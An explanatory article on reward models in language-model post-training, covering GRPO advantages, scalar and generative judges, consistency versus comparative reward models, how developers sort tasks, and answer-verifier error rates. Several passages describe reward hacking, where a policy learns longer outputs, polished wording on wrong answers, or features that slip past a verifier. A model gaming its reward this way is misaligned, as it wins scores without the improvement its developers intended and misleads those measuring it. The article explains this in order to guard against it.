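# Consistency and comparative reward models in language-model post-training

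## Reward models in post-training

In pretraining, a language model learns from a huge body of writing to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word). A model with only this training continues whatever text it is given. Post-training is the work that developers do afterwards to make the model useful. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates the difference with an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has not been post-trained, names George W. Bush and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and fragments of web-page metadata. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

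Lambert sorts post-training into three methods. In instruction fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers token by token. Preference fine-tuning pushes it towards responses that people prefer, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards pushes it towards answers that a checker can confirm. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own responses instead of imitating examples. Something scores those responses, and the training algorithm changes the model so that it produces more of what scored well.

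The model under training is the policy. In reinforcement learning generally, a policy is a rule for choosing actions, and Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, spell out how the term carries over. The situation at any moment is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the action is the next token. The policy $\pi_\theta$, with weights $\theta$, gives every possible next token a probability. When the reward depends only on the finished response $y$ to a prompt $x$, training tries to maximize the average reward of the policy's responses:

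$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[R(x,y)\right]$$

A reward of this kind is a number assigned to a response that the policy has already written. It can make the tokens of that response more or less probable in future, but it doesn't show the policy how to correct them. The policy therefore has to produce a good response itself, at least occasionally, before a reward can reinforce it. The reward model, which produces the number, in effect defines what counts as good. If it favours long responses, the policy will drift towards longer responses even if nobody wanted them. This is reward hacking, in which the policy gains reward without the improvement that the designers wanted to measure.

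### From rewards to advantages

A reward of 0.6 may be excellent on a hard prompt and poor on an easy one, so training algorithms usually measure a reward against some baseline. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), takes the baseline from the policy's other attempts at the same prompt. It samples a group of $G$ responses, collects their rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, and computes an advantage for each:

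$$\hat{A}_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Every token of response $i$ receives the same advantage. A positive value raises the probability of those tokens, a negative value lowers it, and the size sets how strongly. (GRPO also limits how far one update can move the policy and penalizes drift from a reference copy of it, but neither device changes how rewards become advantages.)

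Suppose the policy answers a question four times and only the first answer is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25\times0.75}\approx0.433$. The right answer gets $0.75/0.433\approx+1.73$, and each wrong one gets $-0.25/0.433\approx-0.58$. The values for the other possible groups of four are as follows.

| Rewards in the group | Advantage of each right answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
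|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | (none) |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | (none) | 0 |

These figures use the population standard deviation, as Bay and Yearick (2026) do in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) uses the sample version, with $n-1$ in the denominator, which would change the first row to +1.5 and −0.5 but keep the signs and the three-to-one ratio. Read from top to bottom, the table also roughly follows a training run. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) observes that as the policy improves, right answers receive advantages close to zero while the few remaining failures receive increasingly large negative ones.

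Four equal rewards give no signal at all, because every reward sits exactly at the mean. Bay and Yearick make this precise for right-or-wrong rewards. If $k$ of the $G$ answers are right, the update from that group is

$$g=\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\,(\bar{s}_+-\bar{s}_-)$$

where $\bar{s}_+$ is the average direction in which the weights would have to move to make the right answers more probable, and $\bar{s}_-$ is the same for the wrong ones. The factor in front is the group's standard deviation again. It comes to 0.43 for one right answer in four and 0.5 for an even split, and to zero when the group is unanimous. Unanimous groups are not rare, either. A policy that succeeds with probability $p$ produces one with probability $p^G+(1-p)^G$, so a prompt that it solves one time in ten, sampled four times, yields nothing in about 66% of cases. On Big-Math, a set of 215,608 mathematics problems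 with recorded success rates, Bay and Yearick put the share of silent groups at 44% for groups of eight. A variant of GRPO called DAPO discards such groups. Another, Dr. GRPO, keeps the subtraction of the mean and drops the division.

The formula also discards information. Adding 5 to all four rewards, or multiplying them all by ten, leaves the advantages unchanged. Rewards of 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 therefore produce the same advantages, +1.73 and −0.58, as one right answer and three wrong ones, even if the 0.1 difference is mostly noise. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that in a group of two, the advantages depend only on the sign of $r_1-r_2$.

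### Scores learned from comparisons

For a mathematics problem the reward can come from a rule. For most of what people want from a chatbot no rule exists, and the older solution is to learn a score from choices. An annotator sees two responses to the same prompt and picks one. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects such picks to scores by assuming that each response has a hidden strength $r$ and that the probability of A beating B is the logistic function of the difference:

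$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. A lead of 1 gives about 0.73, and a lead of 2 about 0.88.

A scalar reward model is a neural network that supplies these scores. The usual construction, as Lambert describes it, adds a small linear layer to a language model to map its internal state at the last token to a single number. The model is then trained on pairs of responses by minimizing $-\log P(\text{chosen}\succ\text{rejected})$. If the network scores the chosen response 2 points higher, the loss is about 0.13 and training changes little. If it scores the rejected response 2 points higher, the loss is about 2.13, and training raises the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's. After training, the network can score a single response without comparing it to another, so it takes little compute to run inside a training loop.

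The resulting scores are relative, not absolute grades. The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding a constant to every score leaves it unchanged, and no zero point marks where a response becomes acceptable. Since annotators compare responses to the same prompt, the loss also doesn't constrain how scores on one prompt relate to scores on another. A score of 3 means only that the response should be preferred to one scoring 2 on the same prompt about 73% of the time. GRPO suits such scores because subtracting the group mean removes any constant that the reward model has added for a given prompt. *DeepSeekMath* notes that group-relative advantages fit reward models trained on comparisons.

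When each response gets a single number, a response A that scores above B must also score above C if B does, although people sometimes prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Pan and colleagues also object that the number comes with no explanation that anyone could inspect, and that the added layer gives a text-generating model a task quite unlike the one it learned in pretraining, which can hurt its performance on unfamiliar material.

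### Verdicts in text

A generative reward model uses a language model as it is and has it write the verdict. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of the field, defines the type by its output, which is text rather than the number a scalar reward model produces. The text may grade one response or, as Zhong, Shen and colleagues (2025) note in *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models*, pick the better of two. Any model used to evaluate responses is called a judge. A thinking judge writes out its reasoning before the verdict, while an answer-only judge gives just the verdict.

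Mahan, Phung and colleagues published an early systematic comparison of the designs, *Generative Reward Models*, in October 2024. They showed Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small general-purpose model, prompts with two responses each from UltraFeedback, a collection of about 61,000 preference pairs. With no reasoning and no further training, the model picked the response labeled as better in 52.25% of cases, barely above the 50% expected by chance. When it reasoned first, the figure rose to 67.75%. Training on the labels helped more, even without reasoning. An answer-only judge reached 73–74%, about the same as a Bradley-Terry scalar reward model trained on the same pairs.

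To train a thinking judge, Mahan and colleagues had the model write reasoning and a verdict for each pair, then trained it to favour reasoning whose verdict matched the label over reasoning whose verdict did not. This judge matched the others on UltraFeedback, at 73.9%, and did better on RewardBench, a benchmark of pairs from other sources, where it scored 81.9% against 78.9% for the answer-only judge. The gap widened when the training pairs came from mathematics, code and logic. With that training, the thinking judge scored 87.2% on RewardBench's reasoning problems and the answer-only judge scored 70.8%, while the scalar reward model did worse than chance.

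One of the paper's examples illustrates what the reasoning adds. A user asks for the names of two animal species that live in the ocean. Response A is "Dolphin and shark", and response B lists sharks, whales and dolphins. The untrained judge compares them on helpfulness, depth and level of detail, and picks B because it offers more. The trained judge also criticizes A as thin, but picks it because the user asked for two.

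These results are old for this field, and the model was small. The generative scores also come from a majority vote over 32 samples per pair, which is a lot of computing for one verdict. Accuracy on labelled pairs also does not measure the quality of a policy trained against the judge. But the rest of this subject builds on the same basic arrangement, in which a language model reads two responses and writes which is better.

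### A right answer and a better story

A consistency reward model checks whether a response's answer means the same as a stored reference answer, and usually gives 1 if it does and 0 if it does not. For example, a prompt might contain a passage about a ferry that ran from 1911 until a bridge replaced it in 1934, and ask what year the ferry stopped running. The reference answer is 1934. "It stopped in 1934" and "1934, when the bridge opened" both get 1, while "1911" gets 0, however well written the response is. *Hunyuan-TurboS* (2025), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company Tencent, describes a component of this type, a lightweight classifier that ignores differences in spacing, unit format and synonyms. Because a consistency reward model checks whether an answer matches the reference rather than whether it is true, a wrong reference answer produces wrong rewards.

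Suppose a second prompt asks for a short story about a locksmith who has lost her keys. A stored story can't serve as the reference answer the way "1934" did, because a consistency reward model would pass only paraphrases of it and fail every original story, however good. A judge can instead compare two stories and pick the better one, and a generative reward model that does this is called a comparative reward model. In its text-understanding training, Hunyuan-TurboS uses a consistency model for objective questions and a comparative model for open-ended tasks.

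A consistency reward model, as the term is used here, compares the policy's answer with something outside the judge. The literature also uses "consistency" for a judge's agreement with itself, which does not guarantee that its judgments are correct. *ConsistRM* (2026) trains a generative judge with rewards for the stability of its own answers and critiques, and Mahan and colleagues use "self-consistency" for the majority vote over repeated samples.

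Whether a response matches the reference doesn't depend on the other responses, so all four responses in a group can fail. When responses are compared with each other, some response will be judged better even if all four are bad. GRPO turns both kinds of verdict into advantages with the same formula, but only the first kind ensures that no wrong answer receives a positive advantage, provided the check is accurate. This is because, with rewards of 1 and 0, a failing response can never be above the group's mean. Suppose instead that a judge ranks four stories in a clear order, and each story's reward is the share of the other three that it beats. The rewards are then 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and the advantages are about +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. These advantages are the same whether the four stories are excellent or dreadful, so if all four are dreadful, training still makes two of them more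 probable.

This is less damaging than it sounds when the policy is still weak. Four wrong dates all receive the same reward, so the policy learns nothing from them, whereas comparing four weak stories still moves it towards the least weak. When nobody can say what full success on a task would be, this may be the only training signal available. The problem is clearer if the judge compares responses to the ferry question without the reference. If two responses both give the wrong date, 1911, the judge picks the better-worded one, and the policy learns to improve its wording without correcting the date.

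*Hunyuan-TurboS* acknowledges that ordinary group normalization can give positive advantages to poor answers, and it describes rescaling the rewards within each group so that undesirable responses receive negative values. It gives no formula. Any such adjustment needs a standard for "undesirable", which a ranking of the group does not provide. The standard has to come from another source, such as a reference answer, a pointwise score (a grade for one response on its own) or a rubric (a list of criteria for the prompt that a judge checks one by one).

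## Deciding which tasks get which reward

Only some tasks have a reference answer to grade against, so a developer has to sort prompts before training starts. *Hunyuan-TurboS* sorts them mainly by subject. Its first stage of reinforcement learning covers logic, coding, mathematics and science, where most rewards come from running code or checking an answer against a stored one. The second stage adds 160,000 general prompts in twelve tracks, each with its own reward service. The division between a consistency model and a comparative model applies in its simplest form to only one of these tracks, text understanding.

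| Track | Rewards |
|---|---|
| Text understanding | Consistency model for objective questions, comparative model for subjective or open-ended tasks |
| Translation | Generative reward models trained on experts' annotations |
| Creative writing | Comparative models, blended with automated checks on the prompt's instructions |
| Knowledge questions | Detectors of invented facts, with and without a reference, plus models of user experience |
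| Finance, law and medicine | Consistency checks that pick out exam questions, which then supply preference data |
| Complex instructions | Tools that extract constraints and test them, plus general critic and reward models |
| Long documents | An additional critic model for invented facts |
| Role-play and multi-turn dialogue (two tracks) | Critic models and general reward models |
| Agents | Rules applied to each action |
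| Safety | Classifiers and refusal heuristics, which select pairs for preference data |
| Other languages | Generative reward models, which also help to select prompts |

The professional exams are an odd case because their questions presumably have right answers, yet the consistency check is used there to find questions on which the policy's answers are unstable. Those questions then become material for preference data.

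Knowledge questions don't follow the simple rule either, probably in part because comparing a response with the reference checks only part of it. For example, a response explaining why a bridge replaced a ferry may give the correct reason but add three invented details about the bridge. A consistency check would pass that response, but a detector of invented facts might not.

Comparison is also used more widely for factual tasks than the table suggests. Elsewhere, *Hunyuan-TurboS* describes a generative reward model that is trained to pick the better of two responses and handles most situations. The model is always given a reference answer. For a factual question that the policy must answer from memory, the reference is the correct answer. For a story, it is a curated example that serves as a loose guide.

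*Hunyuan-TurboS* does not test this division. The usual test would be an ablation, an experiment that removes or swaps one component and retrains the model. Tencent could, for example, have given the objective text questions to the comparative model and changed nothing else. The main text has no such experiment, and the appendix contains only a leaderboard from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between anonymous responses. The model scored 1356 there and placed in the top five for creative writing, but it had also learned from three million fine-tuning examples and gone through several other stages of training. Pan and colleagues warn that gains are generally hard to interpret because the effect of a reward is mixed up with the effects of the training algorithm, the choice of data and the sampling method. The report is good evidence of what Tencent's engineers chose to do, but it does not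 estimate how much the choice mattered.

### How other developers divide tasks

DeepSeek had divided tasks in a similar way a few months earlier. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) uses rules to check answers wherever possible, because rules are hard to manipulate. When the correct answer is free-form, a reward model judges whether the response matches it. For creative writing and other prompts with no definite answer, the reward model receives only the prompt and the response.

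Four later reports also use checks to reward some tasks, but they differ in how they reward the rest: ByteDance's *Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025), Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), MiniMax's *MiniMax-M1* (2025) and StepFun's *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026). All four companies are Chinese, like Tencent, so the comparison is a poor guide to practice elsewhere.

| Report | Tasks with a checkable answer | Open-ended tasks |
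|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* | Rules, or a reward model that looks for a match | Reward model that reads one response |
| *Seed1.5-Thinking* | Unit tests, puzzle checkers, or a language model that compares the answer with a reference | Comparative reward model |
| *Qwen3 Technical Report* | Rules, or a language model that scores the response against a reference | Scalar reward model trained on human preferences |
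| *MiniMax-M1* | Rules, or a generative model that grades agreement with the reference on five levels | Comparison with a reference answer, scored −1, 0 or 1 |
| *Step 3.5 Flash* | Rules, or a model-based checker for science and mathematics | Comparison with a fixed reference; a rubric for research reports |

Qwen3 is an exception, and shows that a developer can train on open-ended tasks without comparing responses. But *Seed1.5-Thinking* gives a reason to prefer comparison. ByteDance trains on checkable and open-ended prompts together, and found that a comparative reward model made this mixed training more stable. The paper proposes that this is because the comparative model's reward is the probability it gives to a "yes" or "no" verdict, which always lies between 0 and 1, whereas a conventional reward model sometimes produces extreme scores that clash with the checker's. This explanation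 is plausible, but the paper gives no figures to support it.

The developers also classify some of the same subjects differently. ByteDance groups translation and knowledge questions with creative writing as unverifiable tasks, while MiniMax sends factual problems to a checker if they have an objective answer. The disagreement is partly about labels. "Knowledge question" covers both "What is the capital of Peru?" and "How do vaccines work?", but only the first has a one-word answer, so a developer who sorts by subject will misclassify one of them.

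Some prompts need both kinds of reward. ByteDance scores a separate class of data with both the checker and the reward model, and MiniMax does the same for instructions with explicit constraints. StepFun lets certain faults override the comparison, so a response with fabricated citations gets zero however well it reads.

None of these reports isolates the effect of assigning different rewards to different tasks. The closest evidence is an ablation in *Step 3.5 Flash*, where a model-based checker for science and mathematics beat a rule-based one by an average of 2.0% over 450 training steps. But that ablation compares two ways of checking an answer and doesn't test a comparative model on the same questions.

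### A sorting procedure

Before choosing between the two reward models, a developer should ask whether an ordinary program could check the answers instead. This is possible more often than it looks, because a program that can test whether an answer meets the required conditions doesn't need a stored answer. A Sudoku may have several valid solutions, so *RLVE* (2025), which describes a set of automatically checked training problems, tests a proposed solution against the puzzle's rules instead of matching it to one stored grid.

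For prompts that no program can check, three questions do most of the sorting:

1. Is there one answer?
2. Can someone write it down briefly?
3. Would two experts, working separately, agree on it?

If all three answers are yes, the prompt can go to a consistency reward model. If any is no, it should go to a comparative one, unless a small change to the prompt would fix the problem.

A consistency reward model suits short answers, such as a number or a name, because it gives one verdict on whether two answers mean the same thing. A page-long response may agree with the reference on four points and contradict it on a fifth, and a score of 1 or 0 describes that poorly. Developers already screen for this problem. MiniMax discards mathematics problems with several sub-problems. A theorem can have many valid proofs, and both MiniMax and Tencent leave proofs out. When preparing its first reasoning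 examples, Alibaba used a language model to remove prompts with several sub-questions and requests for general text.

An answer can also be so brief that it is easy to guess. A true/false question passes all three tests, but a policy that guesses will be right half the time. A group of four guesses has a $1-2\times0.5^4=87.5\%$ chance of containing both right and wrong answers, and training on a mixed group reinforces whatever reasoning came before the lucky guesses. MiniMax removes true/false questions for this reason and rewrites multiple-choice questions so that the policy has to produce the answer itself.

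Experts should agree on the reference answer. If half the field would reject it, it is only an opinion, and the policy will learn it as fact. StepFun limits its science data to unambiguous questions with a single determinable solution. To check agreement, experts should answer without seeing the reference, since accepting a given answer is easier than arriving at it.

Four prompts show how the questions work in practice.

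A consistency reward model is clearly suitable when a user supplies a contract and asks when the lease ends. The question has one short answer, and any two lawyers should find the same clause. If the user asks when the agreement began, however, one lawyer may give the date of signature and another the date on which it took effect. Rewording the question would fix this, whereas switching to a comparative judge would not, because the judge would also have to guess which date the user meant.

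Summarization belongs with a comparative reward model, because two good editors would write different summaries of the same article, and neither would mean quite the same as a stored one. The editors may still agree on which of two summaries is better, which is the only agreement a comparative judge needs. The judge should have the article, because an elegant summary can still contain a false claim.

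Thoughtful people disagree about whether it is wrong to break a promise to a person who has died, so comparison is the better choice for this question. A careless developer might file the prompt as objective because "yes" is easy to write as a reference answer, but a consistency reward model would then penalize every careful argument for "no". A judge comparing responses can prefer the one that deals with the strongest considerations on each side, though it may still be biased towards one conclusion. A question about what Kant wrote on lying also concerns ethics, but it can be treated as objective because its answer is in a text.

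**A poem with a required line count.** A request for a fourteen-line poem about a lighthouse involves two tasks. A program can count the lines, and a comparative reward model can judge the poem. The reward model alone might prefer a lovely poem of thirteen lines to a decent one of fourteen, which would teach the policy that the count is optional. The program alone would give full marks to fourteen lines of one word each. This is why Tencent blends its creative-writing comparisons with automated checks. The two scores must then be combined into one reward, which can be done in several ways.

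### Two sorting errors

One error is to use a consistency check on open-ended work, which penalizes good responses for differing from the reference. Suppose the prompt asks for a title for an essay on planting trees in cities, and the stored answer is "Streets with Roots". The policy generates four good titles, but none means the same as the reference. All four get 0, so the policy learns nothing from them, which wastes compute but does no other harm.

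The harm begins when one of the four is a weak paraphrase of the stored title, such as "Roots in the Streets". The paraphrase gets 1 and the other three get 0, so training makes the paraphrase more probable and the others less so, even if all three are better titles. Over many updates, the policy would move towards the stored title and away from other titles. The average reward would rise throughout, so a developer watching only that number would think training was going well.

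The opposite error is to use a comparison on factual work. A judge that can't see the reference may go by the wording, as in the ferry example, and the damage depends on how often a better-written wrong answer beats a right one. Suppose two of four responses are right and two are wrong. Let $q$ be the probability that the judge prefers a right response to a wrong one, and suppose it chooses at random between two right responses or two wrong ones. If the reward is the share of the other three responses that a response beats, the average rewards are

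$$R_{\text{right}}=\frac{0.5+2q}{3},\qquad R_{\text{wrong}}=\frac{0.5+2(1-q)}{3}$$

and the right responses lead by $(4q-2)/3$. With $q=0.9$ the lead is 0.53, and training mostly goes in the right direction. With $q=0.5$ there is no lead. If $q$ falls to 0.4, the wrong responses lead by 0.13 and the policy learns, on average, to give them more often. A judge could fall that low on a question it can't answer itself, if the wrong responses happen to be fluent and detailed and the right ones are curt.

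The evidence that judges behave this way in training is indirect. MiniMax found that its generative reward models preferred longer outputs to concise ones that might have been better, whatever the quality of the reasoning, but this doesn't show how often a wrong answer beat a right one. There is better evidence that giving the judge the correct answer helps. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025), a 27-billion-parameter judge called DeepSeek-GRM exceeded 90% accuracy on questions with verifiable answers when it had the correct answer as a reference. It scored responses one at a time, so the result is stronger evidence for supplying a reference than for comparing responses.

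The first error is also easier to catch. If a strong model almost never passes the check on a prompt, the prompt is either very hard or has no single answer, and someone should review it. Developers often run a similar filter for other reasons. MiniMax keeps a mathematics problem only if a strong model solves it sometimes but less than 90% of the time, and a similar filter would remove many open-ended prompts mixed in with the factual ones. A comparison always produces a winner, so its results don't reveal the error. To find the error there, a developer has to add some questions with known answers to the comparative prompts, hide the answers from the judge, and estimate $q$ from how often the right response wins.

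## Checking an answer against a reference

A consistency reward model finds the final answer in a response, puts that answer and the reference into a comparable form, and returns 1 if they mean the same thing and 0 if they don't. Researchers usually call a program or model that does this an answer verifier.

*AutoVerifier* (Zhao, Shi and Shi, 2026) gives the example of a physics question that asks for a torque in newton metres. The reference answer is "6.79Nm", and the response ends with the bare number 6.79. The verifier extracts 6.79 from the surrounding working and normalizes it, which means removing differences of form. Here it can add the missing unit because the question allows only one. The answers then match, so the response scores 1. If the question had left the unit open, 6.79 might have meant pound-feet, and accepting it would have been unjustified.

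### From a response to a 1 or 0

Extracting the answer is easy when the policy states it in a fixed form. *Step 3.5 Flash* includes a prompt for a multiple-choice benchmark that asks the model to finish with "The answer is (X)", so a program only has to search for that phrase. But policies don't always follow such instructions. A response may give two final answers, or explain how to look up the answer without stating one.

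Zhao and colleagues built a verifier that combines coded rules with a language model, then disabled the rules one group at a time and left the model to handle the affected responses. Disabling the rules for invalid or conflicting outputs lowered average accuracy by 0.43 points, the largest drop for any group. Disabling the rules for symbolic mathematics and intervals lowered it by 0.21 points.

A response that reaches the length limit before giving an answer has no answer to extract. Giving it a reward of 0 would treat an unfinished solution as a wrong one and discourage long reasoning. StepFun therefore uses a second network to estimate the reward the response would have received if finished, and assigns that estimate. Training remained stable even when 20% of responses reached the limit.

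Deciding which differences matter is harder, because it depends on the question. Zhao and colleagues use the example of $1+3.14$ and $1+\pi$. The answer $1+3.14$ is wrong if the problem asks for an exact value, but it can be right in an applied problem that expects a rounded value of $\pi$. The two numbers differ by about 0.04%, so a tolerance loose enough for the applied problem would also accept the wrong answer to the exact one. The verifier therefore has to read the question as well as the two answers. The question also determines whether order matters. "5 and 3" matches "3 and 5" if the question asks for the roots of an equation, but not if it asks for a pair of coordinates.

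### Rules, classifiers and generative verifiers

The simplest verifier compares the two answers as strings, so it rejects "0.50" when the reference is "0.5". Math-Verify, a widely used open-source library, parses both as mathematical expressions, so it can accept $x(x+1)$ for $x^2+x$. Rule-based verifiers like these run quickly, and anyone can read the code to find out why it rejected an answer, but a programmer has to anticipate every form a right answer might take.

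A small classifier learns these variations from examples instead. The Tencent classifier described earlier, which *Hunyuan-TurboS* calls the Answer Consistency Model, works this way. Because the classifier is fast, Tencent uses it to filter data before training as well as to supply rewards during training.

A classifier gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning, so it is probably better suited to differences in wording than to differences that require calculation. For example, if the reference answer is 0.25 moles per litre and the response gives 250 millimoles per litre, checking that they match requires a unit conversion. For science questions, Tencent trained a separate generative verifier that can reason in several steps and handle unit conversions, approximations, equivalent formulas and chemical notation. Tencent uses its verdicts as rewards and for rejection sampling, in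 which a developer generates several responses and keeps those that pass. *Hunyuan-TurboS* gives no error rate for either model, so nobody outside Tencent can tell how much the extra reasoning improves accuracy.

StepFun has published more detail about its generative verifier. It uses gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and gives it the question, the response and the reference answer, with instructions to grade strictly. The instructions in *Step 3.5 Flash* run as follows:

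1. Reject the response if it is incomplete, repeats itself several times or has no clear final answer.
2. Compare the final answer with the reference, and allow differences that come only from rounding.
3. If the answers match, check each step of the reasoning, and reject the response if any step is wrong.
4. Reject the response if it ignores a required format or gets any sub-question wrong.

This makes it harder to interpret the 2.0% gain over Math-Verify, the rule-based checker in StepFun's ablation. The verifier's instructions let it reject a right answer that rests on faulty reasoning, which Math-Verify can't do, so some of the gain may come from the stricter standard. Running the same verifier without the third instruction would separate the effect of that standard from the rest of the gain, but StepFun reports no such run.

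Generative verifiers also require a lot of computing. Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) point out in *VerifyBench* that generating a verdict takes about as much computing as generating the policy's response. A developer can reduce this computing by letting code handle the easy cases, as Zhao and colleagues do. They collected the errors that their verifier made on a pool of 5,000 examples and had GPT-5.5 propose rules to correct them. Each rule could return "correct", "incorrect" or "abstain", and they accepted a rule only if it introduced no new errors in the pool. In testing, a smaller model, GPT-5.4-Mini, judged every response on which the rules abstained.

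The rules decided 32% of the test responses and matched the benchmark's label every time. They corrected 149 errors that the model would have made alone, which raised average accuracy from 91.3% to 93.1%. Rules can evidently be very accurate on the answers they fit, though they do badly when they are also used to judge the rest.

*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "verifier" more loosely, for a judge that has no reference answer. The judge grades responses on a 20-point scale, and the reward is the average grade, weighted by the probability the judge gives each grade. This reward is finer-grained than a score of 1 or 0. In GRPO training on mathematics problems, however, Kwok and colleagues report that it improved sample efficiency by a factor of only about 1.1, so a graded score may add little where right and wrong are clear.

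### Error rates by type of answer

To build VerifyBench, a benchmark for verifiers, Yan and colleagues drew questions from 41 sources, collected responses from 22 language models and had at least two people judge the responses to each question. They kept 1,000 questions, divided equally among four types of answer, with one right and one wrong response to each question, so a verifier that guessed would be wrong half the time.

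They also built a harder set. They generated about 1.45 million responses, asked five language models to judge them, and looked for responses on which the models split three to two. After human labelling, they kept 1,000.

The table gives error rates in percent, calculated from the published accuracies. The first row is a set of rules. The next three are models trained specifically to verify answers, including one that Su and colleagues built in 2025 for subjects beyond mathematics. The last two are general-purpose models.

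| Verifier | Numbers | Expressions | Multiple choice | Text | All types | Hard set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify | 14.4 | 24.4 | 45.0 | 48.4 | 33.1 | 24.0 |
| xVerify-0.5B-I | 20.4 | 25.6 | 11.2 | 12.8 | 17.5 | 21.9 |
| Tencent-Qwen2.5-7B-RLVR (Su and colleagues) | 3.2 | 4.6 | 7.0 | 9.2 | 6.0 | 27.8 |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 5.8 | 10.2 | 3.2 | 10.6 | 7.5 | 12.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.4 | 6.0 | 1.0 | 7.4 | 4.2 | 28.2 |
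| gpt-oss-120b | 2.0 | 5.2 | 0.8 | 8.6 | 4.2 | 12.1 |

Math-Verify is a mathematics library, so it unsurprisingly does little better than guessing on multiple-choice and text answers. Even on numerical answers, where it should be strong, it makes seven times as many errors as gpt-oss-120b. Text answers are the hardest type for every model except the smallest.

Within the four types, some forms of answer are much harder to check than others. GPT-4o misjudges 12.9% of answers that contain several values, 14.7% of text answers that it has to match by meaning, and 21.9% of equations. Yan and colleagues attribute many such errors to a poor understanding of the question. Models often reject the right values because they are in a different order from the reference, or reject an equivalent expression because it isn't simplified.

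Removing the reference answer raises Qwen3-32B's error rate on VerifyBench from 4.2% to 21.1%. Without the reference, the model has to solve the problem as well as judge the response.

Error rates on the hard set need careful interpretation because 709 of its 1,000 responses are wrong. A verifier that rejected every response would have an error rate of 29.1%, so Qwen3-32B's 28.2% is only slightly better. (Qwen3-32B was also one of the five models whose disagreements defined the set, which puts it at a disadvantage.) Math-Verify appears to do better here than on the ordinary set, probably because rejecting too many responses causes few errors when most of them are wrong. Zhao and colleagues report an error rate of 29.2% for plain string matching on this set, nearly the same as rejecting everything.

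Some models instead accept wrong answers. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, another of the five, made 453 errors on the hard set. Only 291 of the responses were correct, so even if the model rejected all of them, it must have accepted at least 162 wrong ones. Yan and colleagues also observed that larger models tend to accept incorrect answers.

In August 2026, Zhao and colleagues reported newer error rates for their combination of rules and GPT-5.4-Mini: 3.3% on VerifyBench, 7.6% on the hard set, 6.9% on VerifierBench and 10.1% on the science-based SCI-VerifyBench. The combination leads the best rival on each benchmark by between 0.10 and 0.53 percentage points, although they describe it as beating other verifiers by a large margin. On VerifyBench, the lead amounts to three of the 2,000 responses.

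There may also be less room for improvement than these error rates imply. Zhao and colleagues examined 80 cases in which their verifier still disagreed with the label. They traced 53 to faulty labels or ambiguous questions and 27 to mistakes by the verifier.

### How false positives and false negatives affect training

A verifier can reject a right answer (a false negative), usually because the answer has an unexpected form, or accept a wrong one (a false positive). For example, a response might explain at length how to find out who created something, then name the wrong person, and still pass because the explanation sounds sensible.

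How much each kind of error matters depends on how often the policy is right. Suppose a verifier rejects 10% of right answers and accepts 2% of wrong ones. The table shows what happens to 10,000 responses from each of two policies, one that is right 1% of the time and one that is right half the time.

| | Right 1% of the time | Right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Right responses | 100 | 5,000 |
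| Right responses that get 1 | 90 | 4,500 |
| Wrong responses that get 1 | 198 | 100 |
| Share of rewarded responses that are wrong | 69% | 2% |

The verifier is the same in both columns. On the hard prompts, however, there are so many wrong responses that even 2% of them outnumber all the right ones. If $p$ is the share of right responses, $f_-$ the false negative rate and $f_+$ the false positive rate, then the share of rewarded responses that are wrong is

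$$\frac{(1-p)f_+}{p(1-f_-)+(1-p)f_+}$$

The formula also shows which error to fix. When the policy is right 1% of the time, removing every false negative only lowers the share of accepted responses that are wrong from 69% to 66%, while cutting false positives from 2% to 0.2% lowers it to 18%. A developer with very hard prompts should therefore want a strict verifier, even if it rejects some right answers. When the policy is right half the time, false negatives are more common, and the verifier wrongly rejects 500 of every 10,000 responses and wrongly accepts 100.

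Benchmark accuracy can be misleading for the same reason. Half the responses in VerifyBench are right, so its scores apply to a case close to the second column. Suppose a verifier makes each kind of error 4% of the time, about the overall rate of the best models in the table of error rates. If the policy is right 1% of the time, 80% of the responses the verifier rewards would be wrong. Developers should estimate the two error rates separately, on responses from their own policy.

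StepFun similarly checked the programming tests in one of its benchmarks by running submissions whose true outcome it already knew. The tests passed all of the correct submissions but caught only 92.45% of the incorrect ones, so even a check that runs code and uses no language model had a false positive rate of about 7.5%.

Training can still work when most rewarded responses are wrong. In the example, a right response has a 90% chance of a reward and a wrong one has a 2% chance. GRPO compares each reward with the group's average, so right responses still get a positive advantage on average and wrong ones a negative one. If the errors are random, they mainly add noise, so training needs more samples to reach the same point.

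Verifier errors are rarely random, though. If the wrong responses that pass share some feature, the policy can learn to produce it, which is reward hacking. The false positive rate then rises from 2% as training continues.

The harm from consistent false negatives depends on which correct answers the verifier rejects. If it accepts decimals but rejects equivalent fractions, the policy learns to write decimals, which is usually harmless. If it rejects every correct answer to a prompt, training on that prompt can only reinforce wrong answers that the verifier accepts.

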